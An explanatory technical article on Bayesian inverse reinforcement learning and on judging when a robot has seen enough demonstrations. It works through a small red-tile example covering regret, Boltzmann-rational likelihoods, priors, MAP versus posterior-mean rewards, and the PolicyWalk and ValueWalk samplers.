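# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and judging when demonstrations are sufficient

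## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what "enough" can mean

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from records of its behaviour. They produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, on the assumption that the agent is seeking a high total. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions and updates it as more behaviour is observed. A learner, typically a robot, can use that distribution to estimate how badly its own plan might do under the reward function its teacher has in mind. When that risk is low, the learner has reached what is called demonstration sufficiency and can stop asking for demonstrations.

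The question matters because every demonstration takes the time of someone who knows the task, and because people are poor judges of when a robot has seen enough. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) point out that it is hard to tell from a robot's policy or learned reward function whether it matches what the demonstrator intended.

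### The decision problem

The Markov decision process (MDP) is by far the most popular framework for describing the task, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

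The running example is a very small MDP. An agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and has to reach a goal. In either state it has two actions, "cross" and "go round". Crossing takes it over a red tile and gives a reward of $-r$. Going round gives a reward of $-3$ from A and $-6$ from B. Trinh and colleagues illustrate their method with a larger map of this kind, a grid on which white tiles have small negative rewards and red tiles have large negative rewards.

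A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its expected return from a state is the discounted total reward it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

where the agent starts in state $s$, the policy $\pi$ chooses every action, and $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the states that follow. Averaging this value over the starting states gives a single number for the policy, $V^\pi_R$. The best achievable value is $V^*_R$. The optimal Q-value of an action is the expected total from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies a recursive equation:

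$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*_R(s',a').$$

In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. On the red-tile map, each journey is a single decision and the agent pays the whole cost at once, so the second term is zero and discounting has no effect. Crossing has a Q-value of $-r$ from both places, and going round has $-3$ from A and $-6$ from B. The agent should cross from A if $r$ is below 3, and from B if $r$ is below 6.

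Real tasks have far too many states to learn a separate reward for each, so researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ are measurable properties of the situation, and the weights $w$ set how much each one matters. On the map, one feature records whether the agent crosses red and another the length of the way round. The weight on length is $-1$ and the weight on red is the unknown $-r$. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known, larger case in which a learner recovered a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights.

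### Running the problem backwards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the machine looks for a good policy. Some rewards are easy to specify. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop, where the state describes the customer and the shopping cart, the action is the next product to suggest, and the reward is the profit at checkout. The reward for chess is just as simple, with 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. But it is much less clear what reward to specify for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work.

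The inverse problem is to find the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward function. A demonstration is one or more state-action pairs that show what the demonstrator did. It may be a single move or a whole trajectory, so "five demonstrations" can mean five steering decisions in one experiment and five complete drives in another. On the red-tile map, a demonstration is one choice, at A or at B.

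Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 1998. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a close relative, inverse optimal control, to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Ng and Russell (2000) followed with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that do well in a given domain. Economists independently reached much the same mathematics in studying what they call dynamic discrete choice. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, Russell had already observed a difficulty that the field still faces, which is that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

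### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Behavioural cloning skips the reward and fits a policy directly to the recorded state-action pairs, the way one trains an image classifier on labelled pictures. It is simple and often works, but it is weak in situations the records don't cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must learn to drive across a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy can learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but that doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route there too. The same is true on the red-tile map. Recorded choices at A don't show what to do at B, but the cost of the tile is the same from both places, so anything the robot learns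 about $r$ from the choices at A also applies at B.

Russell argued, as Arora and Doshi report, that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still describes what the agent wants. Rawat and Rust recount a test of this with a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy trained to imitate the original behaviour failed completely, while a learned reward allowed the agent to develop a new crawling gait. Bajgar and colleagues add that demonstrators make mistakes, so a learner that plans from the inferred reward can do better than the person it learned from.

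The approach also works at very large scale. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

A learned reward is not always better than a learned policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) bases the choice on which one describes the task more concisely. Ng and Russell thought the reward often did. For robot manipulation, though, the 2018 work notes that the relevant features of a scene are often hard to extract, and without them there is little to build a reward from. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, a reward carries over to a new setting only if it captures a stable preference. If it reflects one city's congestion or a quirk of the sensors, those effects will carry over too.

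### Regret

Judging whether a learner has succeeded requires a measure of error, and Arora and Doshi consider several. Distance between the learned reward and the true one is a bad measure, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the reward values without changing which actions are optimal. Counting the states in which the learned policy disagrees with the demonstrator's is better, but it gives harmless and disastrous disagreements the same weight. They settle on comparing the values of the two policies under the true reward.

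Regret follows the same idea. Also known as the expected value difference (EVD), it is the expected return of the best policy under a reward function minus that of the learned policy:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R.$$

On the red-tile map, suppose the true cost $r$ is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Three policies are worth considering because each is optimal for at least one of these values. Their regrets, averaged over the two starting places, are as follows.

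| Learned policy | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross from A and from B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Go round from A, cross from B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Go round from A and from B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom left entry, the tile's penalty is only 1, so an agent that always goes around it loses 2 from A and 5 from B, an average of 3.5. The table also supports the objections to the other measures. A learner that believes $r$ is 1 when it is 2 has the wrong reward but loses nothing. When $r$ is 4, the top and bottom policies each choose wrongly in exactly one place, but one mistake causes twice as much loss as the other.

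Computing regret requires the true reward, which the learner doesn't have. Researchers can compute regret in a simulation where they wrote the reward themselves, but a robot in someone's kitchen has to estimate regret.

### Three things "enough" might mean

How many demonstrations a learner needs depends on what they are for, and people use "sufficient" for at least three different conditions.

One meaning of "enough" is that the demonstrations have pinned down the reward. On the map, nearly all the probability would be on a single value of $r$. Bajgar and colleagues call this the reward-learning objective, and it is the natural choice when the goal is to study the reward itself. Their examples are research on what motivates mice in a maze and on what drivers prefer.

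"Enough" can also mean that new demonstrations no longer change the inference. This is the easiest condition to check because it requires no estimate of performance. Trinh and colleagues use a version of it as a baseline. In their version, the robot declares the demonstrations sufficient when its policy has stayed the same over a fixed number of consecutive demonstrations.

The third condition is that the learned policy is good enough under the true reward. The learner cannot see that reward, so Trinh and colleagues require regret to be below a chosen threshold with at least a chosen confidence. The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the threshold. The middle policy in the table never has a regret above 1, whatever the tile costs, so anyone who accepts a regret of 1 needs no demonstrations.

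A policy can be good enough long before the reward is known exactly. Suppose that a demonstrator who never errs starts at A and crosses the tile. The cost must then be 1 or 2. The agent doesn't need to know which, because crossing from both places has zero regret in either case. Bajgar and colleagues make the general point that once the learner knows which action is better in a state, further demonstrations may improve its estimate of the reward there without improving its policy.

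With feature-based rewards one can go further and do well without ever finding the right weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this fact, and Gammelli and colleagues set out the reasoning. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ collects on average. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of these totals, $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose that the learned policy's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of those of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, and that the weight vector has length at most 1. Then

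$$|V^{\pi}_R - V^{\pi_E}_R| = |w^\top(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E))| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

This holds for every weight vector of that length, including the true one, so the learner does not need to know the true weights. But the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, the learner's regret can be as large as that shortfall plus $\varepsilon$.

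The more dangerous problem is that the inference can settle while the policy is still poor. Trinh and colleagues warn that a policy may stop changing only because consecutive demonstrations carried very similar information. A robot shown someone loading the same three plates twenty times will stop revising its policy, but that policy may still fail when the robot has to load a wine glass.

Whether a learned reward is good enough also depends on the environment. If we add a third starting place C to the map, with a way round that costs 1.5, the previously harmless difference between a cost of 1 and a cost of 2 now decides whether the agent should cross. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* raises the same concern about testing a learned reward by the behaviour it produces, because the test covers only the environment in which it is run, and the reward may encourage something very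 different in a slightly altered one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge a learned reward by the worst regret it leads to across a family of environments. This is probably unnecessary for a robot that will stay in one kitchen, but if the surroundings are going to change, the extra demonstrations needed to narrow down the reward may be worth collecting.

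### A question about the red tile

On the earlier map with only A and B, the learner knows the cost of each way round and knows that $r$ is 1, 2, 4 or 8, with all four values equally likely at first. The first three journeys all happen to start at A, and the demonstrator goes round each time. How many of these detours the learner must watch before it knows what to do at B depends on how reliably the demonstrator picks the lower-cost way, so the learner needs a model of the demonstrator before it can work out that number.

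## How demonstrations become a probability distribution over rewards

A single observed action makes some reward functions more plausible than others, though it rarely proves anything about them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes how to calculate this plausibility from a prior and a likelihood. The prior is a probability distribution over reward functions that represents what the learner believes before it sees any demonstrations. The likelihood is the probability that the demonstrator would have acted as it did if a particular reward function were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior over rewards, which represents what the learner should believe after seeing the demonstrations.

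### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect a high total reward, not experimenting to see what happens, and that its policy stays the same over time. They also assume that it prefers actions with higher optimal Q-values, without always managing to pick the best one. The usual formula for this is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}},$$

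where the sum runs over all the actions available in state $s$. Mathematicians call this function a softmax, and researchers call a demonstrator who follows it Boltzmann-rational.

The rationality coefficient $\beta$, which some papers write as $\alpha$ or $c$, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ are $e^{\beta(Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,b))}$, so they depend only on $\beta$ times the gap between the two Q-values. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and one whose Q-value is higher by 5 is about 150 times as likely. Under this model, the demonstrator therefore makes many mistakes that lose little value but very few that lose a lot.

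On the red-tile map, the probability of a detour from A is $1/(1 + e^{\beta(3 - r)})$. If the penalty $r$ for crossing is 1, the detour is 2 units worse than crossing, and a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes it 12% of the time. If the penalty is 8, the same demonstrator takes the detour 99% of the time.

The model has some support as a description of people. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) cites studies in which it predicted human actions or allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations, and Trinh and colleagues point to its wide use in economics and psychology. The value of $\beta$ is less well supported. Bajgar and colleagues note that work in this field usually assumes the learner knows $\beta$, and a wrong value can mislead the learner badly.

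Because the policy doesn't change over time, the demonstrator's choices are independent of one another once we fix the reward function and the states in which it made them. The likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations $D$ is then a product with one softmax term per state-action pair:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R),$$

where $(s_i, a_i)$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ pairs in $D$ and each factor is the softmax above. The pairs need not come from one continuous trajectory.

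The denominator of the softmax changes with the reward function because it contains Q-values, but the 2007 paper writes it as a normalising constant $Z$ and then drops it. In the red tile example, going round from A has a Q-value of $-3$ for all four values of $r$, so the numerator stays the same, and a learner that ignored the denominator would learn nothing from a detour. All the information comes from comparing the detour with the action that the demonstrator turned down. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) writes the sum in the denominator out in full, as above.

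### Bayes' rule and the first detour

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)},$$

where $P(D)$ is the average of the likelihood over the prior. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood above omits the probability of the starting state and the transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for each step, which the full probability of a recorded trajectory would include. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write these terms out and show that they cancel. They don't depend on the reward function, so they contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. This is why the learner on the map can ignore that the journeys started at A. The learner still needs the dynamics to compute the Q-values. The cancellation also relies on treating the transition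 probabilities as fixed, so a learner that has to infer them from the same recordings must keep the transition terms.

Here is the whole calculation for one detour from A, with $\beta = 1$ and four equally likely costs.

| Cost of tile, r | Prior | Likelihood of the detour | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.127 |
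| 4 | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.248 | 0.470 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.528, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The detour makes a high penalty for the tile more probable but doesn't rule out any of the values. There is still an 18% chance that the penalty is 1 or 2 and the demonstrator made a mistake.

The posterior after the same detour depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, so the posterior equals the prior. At $\beta = 5$ the four probabilities become 0.000, 0.003, 0.497 and 0.500. Such a reliable demonstrator would almost never go round a tile with a cost of 1 or 2, so those costs are nearly ruled out. But the learner can no longer tell 4 from 8, because the demonstrator would go round in either case. At $\beta = 1$ the learner can tell them apart a little, because a demonstrator facing a cost of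 4 would sometimes cross anyway.

### Choosing a prior

The prior lets a designer put in what is already known about the task. Ramachandran and Amir mostly treat the reward at each state as an independent draw from the same distribution and match that distribution to the kind of problem:

- A uniform prior gives equal density to every reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. It suits a designer who knows nothing except the range.
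- A Gaussian prior centred on zero, or the more sharply peaked Laplacian, suits tasks in which most states hardly matter.
- A Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones.

The prior doesn't have to treat the rewards of different states as independent. Ramachandran and Amir tested an Ising prior on simulated adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. This prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, makes the rewards of neighbouring states correlated. That suits these games because similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the agent has the treasure. The Ising prior produced learned rewards closer to the true ones than uniform or Gaussian priors did.

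A better prior helps most with recovering the reward. Choi and Kim tested this on grids where each region had its own weight and the learner had ten trajectories of 50 steps. On the smallest problem, with 36 weights, replacing a uniform prior with the Gaussian that generated the weights cut the error of the posterior mean from 3.27 to 0.86. Across the four problem sizes where they compared these priors, the correct prior reduced the loss of the resulting policy in two and increased it in the other two.

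### Fixing the scale of the weights

With feature-based rewards, the unknown is the weight vector $w$. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes every regret ten times as large. Brown and Niekum point out that a bound on regret therefore has no meaning until the scale of the weights is fixed. The likelihood depends on the weights and $\beta$ only through the product of $\beta$ and the Q-values, so multiplying the weights by ten has the same effect on it as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot distinguish a demonstrator with strong preferences who acts carelessly from one with weak preferences who acts carefully.

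Researchers usually deal with this by allowing only weight vectors of length 1. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 (the L1 norm), while Trinh and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to 1 (the L2 norm). According to Brown and Niekum, the restriction excludes only the reward function that is zero everywhere, since any other can be rescaled to fit.

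Normalising the weights does affect the inference, though. On the map, the weights on length and on red are $-1$ and $-r$, so their L1 norm is 9 when $r = 8$. Normalising then divides every Q-value by 9, and if $\beta$ stays at 1, the probability of a detour falls from 0.993 to 0.635. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little unless we know how the weights were scaled. The red-tile example instead fixes the weight on length at $-1$, so all penalties are in units of distance.

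### One reward to act on

The simplest way to get a policy from the posterior is to reduce it to a single reward function and plan for that. Two choices of reward function are common, and after one detour they lead to different actions at B.

The MAP reward is the single reward function with the highest posterior probability density, or simply the highest probability when there is a finite list of candidates. On the map it is $r = 8$. Going round from B costs 6, so a learner that plans for the MAP reward goes round. The posterior mean is

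$$0.056 \times 1 + 0.127 \times 2 + 0.346 \times 4 + 0.470 \times 8 \approx 5.5,$$

which is less than 6, so a learner that plans for the mean crosses. (Both go round from A.) A second detour from A would raise the mean to about 6.3 and end the disagreement.

If the aim is the highest return on average over the posterior, the mean is the right choice. The proof is short. Let $u_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. This depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. The expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

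$$V^\pi_R = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Now average over the posterior. With known dynamics the $u_\pi(s,a)$ are fixed numbers, so they come out of the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi_R \mid D] = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,a) \mid D] = V^\pi_{\bar R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the posterior mean reward. Every policy's average return equals its return under $\bar R$, so the policy that is optimal for $\bar R$ has the highest average return. It also has the lowest average regret, because regret is $V^*_R - V^\pi_R$ and the average of $V^*_R$ doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks.

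Weighting the regrets from the earlier table by the posterior gives an expected regret of 0.59 for the policy that crosses only from B and 0.86 for the policy that always goes round.

The theorem may not hold if the dynamics are also uncertain, because $u_\pi$ may then vary together with $R$, and the average of their product need not equal the product of their averages. Ramachandran and Amir also state the result for any norm of the loss across states, but this argument does not prove that. A criterion that penalises large losses disproportionately can favour a different policy.

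### The case for the MAP reward

Choi and Kim argued that the mean is a poor summary because it averages over the entire space of rewards, including infinitely many that don't fit the demonstrations. The average can then be a reward function whose optimal policy contradicts what the demonstrator did.

Their example is a row of five states. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns it to the left end. The best policy is to try to move right in every state, and the demonstrations show this action in all five. The learner knows the three middle rewards and has to infer the two at the ends. The MAP reward leads to the correct policy. The posterior mean leads to a policy that keeps the agent at the left end once it is there, contrary to the demonstrations.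 With a uniform prior, the policy from the posterior mean is wrong in two states.

The example favours the MAP reward more than it appears to. Choi and Kim centre the Gaussian priors on the true values, but they also require both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Cutting off a bell curve at its centre removes half of it, so the prior for the right end averages only about 0.54, while the prior for the left end averages about 0.47. The learner's priors therefore rate the two ends almost equally on average, even though they peak at the true values. This only partly explains why the MAP reward gives the correct policy, because it also does so under the uniform prior.

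The MAP policy also did well in larger tests. On a simulated racetrack with 3,150 states, Choi and Kim gave the learner five trajectories from a driver who liked speed. The driver needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy about 25 and the mean policy about 33. On the grids, the MAP policy lost less than the mean policy in all four problem sizes when the prior was correct, and in three of the four when it was uniform. With the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four sizes.

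These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the best average performance only if the posterior is right. The simulated drivers and grid-walkers followed optimal policies, so a model in which they sometimes make mistakes was slightly wrong. The experimenters also had to estimate the posterior mean from samples, and an inaccurate estimate of the mean can give a worse policy than an accurate estimate of the posterior's peak.

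### Where each summary misleads

The MAP reward doesn't show how much probability the other rewards have. After one detour, $r = 8$ is the most likely single cost, but the three lower costs have a combined probability of 0.53, and under all three the agent should cross from B. Ramachandran and Amir warn that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, which makes the highest one unrepresentative. In one of their examples, a demonstrator keeps returning to a state from which it may drift into two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this, but a MAP estimate would select only one of these explanations. Trinh and colleagues still have their robot plan for the MAP reward. Their definition of demonstration sufficiency works with any policy, so the robot can use the full posterior to check how risky that plan is.

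A learner that plans for the mean reward can overlook the risk of a very low reward. It treats a tile with a known penalty of 5.5 the same as a tile whose penalty is probably 4 but might be 20, if their means are equal. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an ageing machine alone costs little on average but is occasionally ruinous, and the policy that is optimal for the mean reward never replaces anything.

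Brown and colleagues also built a grid of red and white cells, similar to a larger version of the red-tile map, and gave the learner one trajectory that stayed on the white cells. The demonstrator never visited the top right corner, where the shortest way out runs through red cells. The policy optimized for the mean reward took this shortcut. A policy optimized instead for performance relative to the demonstrator in the worst 5% of cases avoided red cells altogether.

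Such caution sometimes helps little. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 100 random grids, with five trajectories of five steps each. They scaled returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the optimal policy under the true reward scored 100. With samples from an accurate posterior, optimising for the worst tenth of cases raised the return in those cases only from 59.9 to 62.1, which is less than the standard error of either figure. Under the true reward, the cautious policy scored 75.8 and the policy optimised for the mean scored 75.4. These grids had no rare disasters like those that threaten the factory, so caution had little to prevent.

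### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known alternative attaches probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a distribution over paths whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

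$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{w^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along it and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. The method then finds the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable.

The two models disagree when paths branch unevenly. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the next, so the separate route gets one half and the others get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the Boltzmann model, since equally good routes should be equally likely. They compared the models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The path model gave the withheld routes nearly three times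 the probability that the Boltzmann model did, on average, but its most probable route matched only slightly more of the distance driven, 78.8% against 77.3%.

This difference does not determine whether to keep a distribution over rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning usually returns one weight vector, but the path model does not require this. Choi and Kim show that the usual estimate is the MAP reward under a uniform prior, and Bajgar, Abate and colleagues list the path model among the likelihoods one can use in Bayes' rule.

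Each journey on the red-tile map is a single decision, so with $\beta = 1$ the two models give the same likelihood, and the only remaining difference is between an estimate and a posterior. The likelihood of a detour from A rises steadily with the tile's penalty. If the penalty could be any number, the best-fitting value after one detour would be infinite, because a demonstrator is certain to avoid the tile only when its penalty is infinite. Among the four candidates, the best fit is 8, which makes the agent detour from B. A learner that keeps only this estimate cannot calculate the 53% chance that crossing would have been better.

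## Computing the distribution, and how accurate the approximations are

With four candidate costs for the red tile, the learner can compute four likelihoods and divide each by their total, but this doesn't scale to larger problems. If a map has 64 squares and each square's reward can take ten values, there are $10^{64}$ candidate reward functions. In most applications the rewards are continuous, so the total $P(D)$ becomes an integral, which for this map would be over 64 dimensions.

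That integral has no known formula, because the likelihood contains optimal Q-values. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are linear in the rewards, but the optimal Q-value is the largest of these over all policies. The space of rewards therefore splits into regions, each with its own optimal policy and linear formula. A map with 64 squares and five actions per square has about $5 \times 10^{44}$ deterministic policies.

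Computing the likelihood of even one candidate reward requires solving the planning problem for that candidate, because the probability of the demonstrator's action depends on $Q^*_R$. This is trivial on the red-tile map, where each journey is one decision. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when planning means training a neural network, one solution can take hours, and the inference may need thousands of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still lists this repeated planning as one of the field's two fundamental difficulties.

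### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to avoid computing the integral. The learner takes a random walk through the space of rewards, following rules that make it visit each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The rules use only the ratio of two posterior densities, so $P(D)$ cancels.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward vector $R$ on a grid of regularly spaced values and computes the optimal policy $\pi$ for it. It then repeats these steps:

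1. Pick a neighbouring grid point $\tilde R$ at random as the proposal.
2. Compute the Q-values of the old policy $\pi$ under $\tilde R$.
3. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the action $\pi$ takes, $\pi$ is no longer optimal. In that case, run policy iteration, starting from $\pi$, to find the new optimal policy.
4. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1, P(\tilde R \mid D)/P(R \mid D)\}$. Otherwise stay at $R$ and count it again.

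The second step takes little computation because the values of a fixed policy solve a linear system, $V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R$, where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. A small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy only slightly, so a few rounds are enough.

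On the red-tile map after one detour, suppose the walk is at $r = 4$ and proposes 2 or 8 with equal probability. The detour has a likelihood of 0.731 at $r = 4$ and 0.993 at $r = 8$, so the walk always accepts a move to 8. The likelihood at $r = 2$ is 0.269, so it accepts a move to 2 with probability $0.269/0.731 \approx 0.37$. If proposals beyond either end of the list count as staying put, the long-run shares of time the walk spends at the four values of $r$ are their posterior probabilities: 5.6%, 12.7%, 34.6% and 47.0%.

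It is harder to establish how long the chain must run. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and $N$ states, PolicyWalk comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Trinh and colleagues cite this guarantee when they use MCMC to judge whether demonstrations are sufficient. But the theorem assumes that the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, is at most a constant divided by $N$. Without that assumption, the bound in the proof grows exponentially with $\beta N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

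Ramachandran and Amir say this is not really a restriction, because multiplying the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. That is true, but the rescaling does change the posterior, because shrinking every reward by a factor of $N$ has the same effect on the likelihood as shrinking $\beta$ by $N$. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and rewards of at most 0.01, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.2, so the modelled demonstrator prefers the best action to the worst by odds of at most 1.22 to 1. The theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence for a demonstrator who acts almost at random. The proof also treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant, though this gap in the proof can probably be closed when rewards are this small.

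The practical evidence is better than the theorem. Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk's samples on a 16-state problem with the rewards that actually produced the same trajectory, and the two scatter plots looked very similar. Researchers now usually run several chains and check that they agree.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

The recursive equation for $Q^*$ is hard to solve for Q-values because they appear on both sides. Solving it for the reward takes one step:

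$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

ValueWalk, which Bajgar, Abate and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the walk through the space of Q-values. Each proposal is a full set of Q-values, so the learner can compute the likelihood and the prior without planning. It puts the Q-values into the softmax to get the likelihood, and uses the inverse Bellman equation to get the rewards it needs for the prior. For example, if an action has a Q-value of 8 and leads to a state whose best Q-value is 10, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its reward must be $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$.

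The prior needs a correction, because equal volumes of Q-space don't correspond to equal volumes of reward space. For a single state that always returns to itself, $R = (1-\gamma)Q$, so a range of Q-values of width 1 covers a range of rewards of width only $1-\gamma$. In general the equation has the matrix form $R = (I - \gamma \bar P)Q$, where $\bar P$ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The prior density of the Q-values is then

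$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma \bar P)Q\big)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P).$$

The determinant changes only when the best action in some state changes, so the program can store it and reuse it until then. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. They also prove that a walk with the right long-run distribution over Q-values has the right long-run distribution over rewards.

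The calculation is also easy to differentiate once a softmax replaces the maximum, which allows the use of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method uses the slope of the posterior density to propose points that are far away but still plausible. PolicyWalk takes random steps, which are either so small that successive samples are nearly identical or so large that most are rejected.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues timed three samplers on small gridworlds, which are maps of squares like the red-tile map but larger. One sampler was PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo added, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of speed. The figures are in seconds per effective sample, the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw gives.

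| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

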